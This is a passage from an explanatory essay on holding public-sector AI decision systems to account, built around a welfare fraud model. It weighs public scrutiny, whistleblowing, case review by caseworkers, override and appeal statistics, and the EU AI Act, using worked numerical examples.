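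There is much less evidence on protecting people who speak up, partly because people who are successfully intimidated never file a complaint that researchers could count. Hospital errors show why protection probably matters. Few people usually see an error happen, the patient may never know about it, and managers worry about being sued. A nurse who saw the mistake may be the only person who could report it. A caseworker who realises that a fraud model is miscalculating scores is in much the same position, and it would be unwise to rely on her having the courage to report it.

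Scrutiny also has to come before lock-in, the point after which changing course costs an organisation more than carrying on. American employers must give 60 days' notice before closing a large plant, but there are few documented cases of an employer reversing the decision. Car makers take three to four years to design a model, so a company can't respond quickly to a bad safety rating, even if it wants to. An agency that has signed a five-year software contract and dismissed half its fraud team can't easily change course either.

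Finally, a body with power over the organisation must be obliged to respond. American banks have to publish their mortgage lending by race, income and neighbourhood. Community groups used the figures to accuse banks of discrimination, but they might not have been able to force a change alone. Regulators also considered the figures when a bank applied to merge with another, and researchers observed that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied.

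Even this example is ambiguous. Home loans to Black borrowers rose by 94% between 1993 and 2000, but the economy was strong, and one study found that most of the increase in lending to minorities came from lenders not subject to the merger rule. The general point has other support, though. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which draws on case studies of environmental rules, concludes that disclosure often fails to change behaviour and that rules backed by a legal mechanism show the most promise.

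A scheme that meets these conditions at first can also weaken over time. According to *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), a chapter in the online edition of *Full Disclosure*, governments tend to create disclosure rules in a crisis, when the public is paying attention. A few organisations bear the costs while the benefits are spread over many people, so the organisations keep lobbying against the rules after everyone else has lost interest. Rules last longer where users of the information are well organised or where some of the disclosing organisations gain from openness. A rule that made welfare agencies publish their wrongful flags would have little support inside the agencies, so it would depend heavily on claimants' groups.

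### Selective attention, gaming and overcorrection

Scrutiny can change behaviour and still do little good, because outsiders may not look at the worst problem. When American factories began to publish their toxic releases, newspapers named the "worst polluters" by weight, although a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Research cited by Fung and colleagues compared the 40 firms whose shares fell most on the news with the 40 largest emitters. Only 11 firms were in both groups, and the firms whose shares fell most cut their emissions more. One plant reduced its releases of a chemical named in the press by 86%, while emissions at the company's other plants stayed the same.

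A welfare ministry could repair the fraud model that a newspaper has exposed and leave a similar one in the housing department unchanged. Random inspections would help because they don't depend on what reporters happen to find.

Organisations also learn to improve the published number instead of what it measures. New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart surgery, and one analysis linked these to more operations on healthier patients, who are less likely to die and worsen a surgeon's record. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, warn that hospitals may neglect risks they don't have to report. The welfare agency could lower its published rate of wrongful flags by closing doubtful investigations without recording a result. Such choices can greatly affect results, as when IBM's score on face analysis improved partly because only confident answers were counted.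 An outside auditor who can draw a fresh sample of files makes this gaming harder.

Public pressure can also push an organisation too far. Suppose a scandal over late rent payments makes the agency switch off its fraud model and investigate nobody. This spares 350 honest people a month from being wrongly flagged, but the agency then misses all 300 fraudulent claims instead of 150. If one missed fraud is as bad as w wrongful flags, the total harm is 300w without the model and 150w + 350 with it. Switching the model off therefore reduces harm only if w is below about 2.3. A minister who calls the decision an "overcorrection" is assuming that w is higher than that, and should have to defend the assumption.

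### Secret military systems

When military work is secret, the first step of the chain is very unlikely to happen, so public scrutiny is very unlikely to change behaviour, however good the journalists and auditors are. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines cyber weapons that can attack without a person approving each action. It discusses three operations: Stuxnet, an American and Israeli weapon; NotPetya, a Russian one that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the US government attributes to China. It concludes that no legislature reviewed any of them beforehand. The public learned about Stuxnet from journalists, years later.

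Stuxnet and NotPetya ran on fixed instructions and had little in common with modern AI, so they are better evidence about secrecy than about AI. But cyberweapons are unlikely to become less secret as they become more capable.

Parliamentary committees with access to classified material may be only a partial solution, because the laws that grant this access often bar them from information about particular operations in progress. Malik and colleagues compared six oversight bodies, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. Under current law, at most one of the six could be told about the deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon.

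Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify such a committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive weapon that could harm civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the intended targets and the foreseeable damage to others, and confirm that somebody had weighed this damage against the military aim. Committee members could then question the reviewers in private, because it is much easier to write a false summary than to give consistent false testimony. The public would get a redacted summary.

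This would keep an enemy from learning the target in advance, which is the best reason for secrecy, but it would come too late to stop a weapon that acts within hours. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of whether such questioning works, and they admit that legislators tend to neglect this kind of laborious oversight. They hope a dated notice will be harder to ignore than a general duty to look for problems.

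### AI tools that read public records

AI may make expertise much cheaper where records are open. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo argues that AI could translate technical material for courts, legislators and the public, and point out the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions. In his example, officials took three years to change one number in an American air pollution standard, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. Few community groups could pay an expert to read all that, but an AI model can read the explanation in minutes and answer questions about it.

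Caputo argues the point without testing it, but the chain gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If such tools raised the chances of noticing and understanding a fault from 0.5 to 0.8 each, the share of faults corrected would rise from 10% to about 26% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). However, the same tools also make complaints easier to write. If an ombudsman received ten times as many, many of them mistaken, the chance of action might drop from 0.5 to 0.2, and the share corrected would fall back to about 10%. The ombudsman could use AI to sort the complaints, but would still need staff and legal powers to make an agency answer the valid ones.

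A tool that reads records also can't find facts that nobody recorded. An AI model could read all 409 entries in Canada's register in a moment and find no error rates, because the template has no field for them. New technology has sometimes filled such gaps, as when people near the Fukushima nuclear accident used cheap sensors to make their own radiation maps (Weil and colleagues), but no sensor can measure a fraud model inside a government computer. Caputo wants agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, which would at least give outside readers something to analyse.

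Critics and agencies may also rely on the same few AI models. If an agency uses a model to check its reasoning and a claimants' group uses the same model to look for mistakes, both may miss the same error. The group would be wise to try several models and to keep enough money for a statistician who can check the results and defend them at a hearing.

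## Combining case review with public scrutiny

A statistician can show that a fraud model treats single parents unfairly, but she can't tell from her figures whether a particular claimant forgot to declare a wage. To find that out, someone has to review the claimant's file. Case review costs money, though, and its critics think it gives agencies an excuse for using bad systems. A government that sets up public scrutiny therefore has to decide whether to keep paying for case review.

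### Whether to replace case review or add to it

Green wants institutions to replace individual reviewers as the main safeguard, though he doesn't propose removing the reviewers. He reverses the burden of proof, so that an agency must assume its reviewers will be ineffective until tests show otherwise. He thinks too much human involvement could even make the results worse if an algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little discretion.

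Green also has an argument that better training can't answer. Even ideal reviewers, who follow every sound recommendation and override every mistaken one, would prevent errors but not the harm done by a system that is unjust even when it is accurate, such as one that expands police surveillance. They would also make it harder for critics to argue that the agency should never have adopted the system. This argument is strong against systems with an objectionable purpose but weaker against the welfare agency's model, because many of its critics accept that the agency should look for fraud and object mainly to how often the model is wrong.

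Laux starts from much the same evidence about reviewers but focuses more on repairing case review. He would design it assuming that reviewers may lack skill, time or good motives, and add other checks around them. He agrees with Green that agencies should produce evidence that review works, but he warns that a test needs an agreed measure of success. People can agree to count deaths and injuries, but they disagree about what makes a decision fair. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which examines the roles people play while an AI system runs, similarly finds no ground truth for "safe enough". If a government applied Green's burden of proof strictly to fairness, an agency might never meet it, or might meet it with a number that obscures the disagreement over what is fair.

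Replacing case review would also lose benefits that have little to do with catching errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, give three reasons for having a person oversee an AI system: to correct errors and bias, to have somebody who can answer for the outcome, and to bring empathy to the decision. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing pupil and learns that the pupil looks after younger siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline, which an audit of the school's grading software would not have done.

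Answerability is a less convincing reason to keep case review, given Green's point that reviewers can end up blamed for other people's choices. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, Laux cited Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After two Boeing crashes, he said, people first blamed the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. The need for empathy is a better reason, at least where caseworkers have enough time and discretion to act on what they hear.

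### A thousand errors and two checks

Case review and public scrutiny also catch different errors. Suppose an agency uses an AI system for 10,000 decisions a year and 1,000 are wrong. Of these, 500 are one-off errors, such as a misread scan of a payslip. The other 500 are systematic errors, all caused by the same faulty rule about irregular income.

Reviewers catch 40% of the one-off errors, because something else in the file contradicts the output. They catch only 5% of the systematic errors, because each looks reasonable by itself. In total, they catch 225 errors a year (200 one-off and 25 systematic) and miss 775.

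Now suppose that outsiders expose the faulty rule and the agency repairs it. The repair prevents the 475 systematic errors that reviewers would have missed in each later year, but none of the one-off errors. If the agency uses the system for five years and repairs it after d years, the number of errors that get through is:

- with case review alone: 5 × 775 = 3,875
- with public scrutiny alone: 2,500 + 500d
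- with both: 1,500 + 475d

| Time until repair | Public scrutiny alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2,750 | about 1,740 |
| 1 year | 3,000 | 1,975 |
| 2 years | 3,500 | 2,450 |
| 3 years | 4,000 | 2,925 |
| 4 years | 4,500 | 3,400 |
| Never | 5,000 | 3,875 |

Public scrutiny alone does better than case review alone if the system is repaired within two years and nine months. England's exam regulator withdrew its calculated grades in four days, but Robodebt ran for about four years before the Australian government halted it, and Dutch parents waited a decade for a repair. In the two slower cases, working case review would have prevented more errors than public scrutiny did, although Robodebt had largely done away with case review.

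The main argument for having both checks is that they hardly overlap. Even if the repair comes after one year, dismissing the reviewers would let another 1,025 errors through.

The example assumes that all errors do equal harm and that the repair introduces no new fault. Its most doubtful assumption is that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. The system gets 9,000 decisions a year right. If reviewers wrongly reversed 2.5% of them, they would create 225 new errors and cancel out their benefit. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies when an agency has both checks. The agency needs to know how often its reviewers correct errors and how often they introduce them.

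### Laux's six principles

Laux borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust. Regular elections, for instance, assume that some politicians will abuse their power. Laux reduces Sztompka's twelve democratic principles to six for the people who oversee AI. He mainly has public bodies in mind, so most of the six principles are easy to apply to the welfare agency.

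| Principle | What it could mean at the welfare agency | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The agency shows why it uses the model and that its reviewers can do their job | A written report can make a disputed idea of fairness look settled |
| Periodical mandates | An outside auditor serves a fixed term, then another takes over | Each new auditor has to learn the system |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Groups can amplify their members' mistakes |
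| Limited powers | Overseers check one another, and none controls the whole process | Power may pass to a body that knows less |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal or sue when review fails | They first have to find out how it failed |
| Transparency | The agency publishes how review works and how well reviewers perform | Ordinary people must be able to understand the results |

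The principles sometimes conflict, most clearly over auditors. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the agency, and a fixed term removes that reason. But if an auditor needs a year to understand the fraud model and serves for two, the agency has an inexperienced auditor half the time. With a six-year term, that falls to a sixth of the time, but the auditor has longer to become friendly with the staff. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of expertise. Two auditors with staggered terms would also help, since one would always know the system, though the agency would have to pay both.

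Laux thinks that the AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification may guard against bad motives, but that two people are almost always too few to improve a judgement by pooling opinions. He would add a third person if the aim were to improve the judgement.

Laux derived the principles from democratic theory and did not test them on working reviewers. He is more confident that they would restrain bad motives than that they would make anyone more skilled.

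### Overrides and appeals as public evidence

In the example, reviewers catch only 25 systematic errors a year. Correcting these achieves little, but they could be very valuable as evidence. If ten caseworkers share the work, each catches two or three, which looks like chance. If all ten must record a reason for every override, the agency's log will show 25 overrides for irregular income. If that prompted a repair after one year instead of three, it would prevent 950 further errors.

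Gaube and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in hospitals. A radiologist who corrects an AI system's report on one patient also tells the people who can limit or retrain the system about any unusual pattern. But those people usually work for the hospital or its supplier and may prefer not to disclose the fault. The welfare agency could open this process to the public by publishing its overrides every month, sorted by reason, and letting caseworkers report patterns directly to an ombudsman.

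The public would learn very little from an override rate alone. Reviewers who correct 225 mistakes in 10,000 decisions have the same 2.25% override rate as reviewers who reverse 225 sound decisions and miss every error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the reasons for overrides and the time spent on reviews as well as the rate, and having someone read a selection of the cases.

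The number of appeals can mislead too, because some groups complain less than others. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests also checking whether people can actually use the procedure, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether the same fault recurs. Someone other than the original decision-maker should re-examine the case. In Australia, regularly publishing the number of successful Robodebt appeals, grouped by reason, would have made it much harder for the government to treat each one as an isolated case.

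The public also needs to know whether reviewers notice errors. Airports test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. The welfare agency could similarly mix 100 invented claims with wrong flags into the real ones. If caseworkers removed the flags from 40 of the invented claims, their true success rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%. Measuring how often they reverse correct decisions would take more work. The agency would need about 1,000 correctly decided test cases to estimate a rate of 2.5% to within one percentage point.

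Such tests cover only errors that somebody anticipated, and they are useless if caseworkers can spot the invented files. They could also become a way to punish staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training, and adds that where managers measure staff by how many cases they finish, overriding the system must not damage a reviewer's career. Publishing results for the whole office rather than for individuals would keep attention on working conditions.

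### What EU law requires and what remains a proposal

Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers deployers, provides some of the material for these links, but most of it stays with the agency or the authorities. The table compares the official text published by the European Commission with what advocates of public scrutiny would need.

| Link between the checks | What the AI Act provides | What remains a proposal |
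|---|---|---|
| Logs for auditors | Deployers keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months and cooperate with authorities | Access for independent researchers |
| Reviewers' reports of patterns | Deployers must report risks to the provider and the authorities; the law protects staff who report breaches | A right to report patterns publicly, even if nobody has clearly broken the law |
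| Override and appeal rates | Article 26 contains no duty to publish them | Regular figures, by reason and by group |
| Tests of case review | Reviewers must have competence, training, authority and support | Published evidence that they catch errors |

A statistician at a large agency could compare error rates between two groups using six months of logs. Agencies would have to keep logs much longer for outsiders like the reporters in Rotterdam, who needed almost two years to get access. Longer storage increases the privacy risk, but an agency could remove names and keep the flags, overrides and reasons.

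If the agency has reason to believe that the fraud model poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the model. A caseworker's report could trigger this duty, but her managers have to act on it. If they ignore it, she can go to the authorities herself, and the EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches. But she may have noticed only a pattern, without knowing whether anyone has broken the law.

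The European Commission's AI Office also runs an online tool for whistleblowers. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally reports on its follow-up within three months. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool covers general-purpose models and systems that the AI Office supervises directly. A welfare caseworker would therefore probably have to approach a national authority. Any person or organisation, including a claimants' group, can use a separate tool to complain about alleged infringements, but not anonymously.

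Nobody has settled how to prove that case review is effective. Laux said on the podcast that an agency could hand a reviewer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then record her as trained. Only a test would show whether she acted on what she read. He would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy before anyone relies on it, but accepts that this is slow and expensive. He also said that an international standard on human oversight was far from finished.

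Missing standards were one reason why EU lawmakers postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also weakened a general training duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but only to take measures that support their learning. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that until the duties for systems like the fraud model apply in December 2027, whether human review is real will depend on contracts, if on anything. A welfare agency that buys software before then could use its contract to require the supplier to hand over logs and allow publication of test results. Waiting for the law would be unwise, since even the postponed rules don't require either kind of publication.

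### When each check relaxes because of the other

Two checks protect people less than expected if those doing each one take less care because of the other. In theory, two inspectors who each find 70% of faults and work independently would together find 1 − 0.3² = 91%. But the second may assume that the first has already done the work. Psychologists call this social loafing, when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone.

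Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether inspectors reduce their effort when they work in pairs. In each of two experiments that imitated breast cancer screening, people searched images for rare targets, about 20 of them alone and 40 in pairs, one after the other. Neither inspector reduced their effort when the second could not see the first's marks, but second inspectors who could see the marks spent significantly less time searching. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

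Other research is less reassuring. Cymek cites a study of people monitoring automated decisions in a simulated chemical plant, in which two people together checked no more of the decisions than one person alone. Two aviation studies found that pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The people in these experiments did the same job, whereas a caseworker and an outside auditor look for different faults. The results are a reason to watch for less careful checking when case review is combined with public scrutiny, but they don't prove that it happens.

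In the five-year example, suppose caseworkers hear that outside auditors now watch the model, and then catch only half as many errors of each kind as before. The agency would still do better with both checks than with fully attentive reviewers alone, unless the repair took longer than about three years and ten months.

Outsiders can also become less vigilant. Laux notes that people tend to trust an AI system more when they know a human is involved, whether or not the human is effective. If the caseworkers' involvement reassures journalists and politicians, and the repair comes after three years instead of one, another 950 errors get through. That is nearly as many as if the agency had dismissed the caseworkers.

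Confusion about who is responsible can have the same effect. When Gaube and colleagues tested a template for planning oversight on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The welfare agency could reduce that risk by stating publicly that caseworkers answer for individual files and a named senior official answers for error rates across all of them. An outside auditor who samples files should also decide each one before seeing the caseworker's verdict. This follows from Cymek's results, although pairs who worked this way also raised more false alarms than people working alone.

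Once the agency repairs a fault that outsiders found, its caseworkers might catch fewer than 40% of the remaining one-off errors. In the example, the repair halves the errors from one decision in ten to one in twenty, and people get worse at finding things as they become rarer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* also reports research in which people monitored highly reliable systems less carefully. The agency would have to repeat its test with invented claims after every major repair to learn whether the caseworkers' catch rate had fallen.
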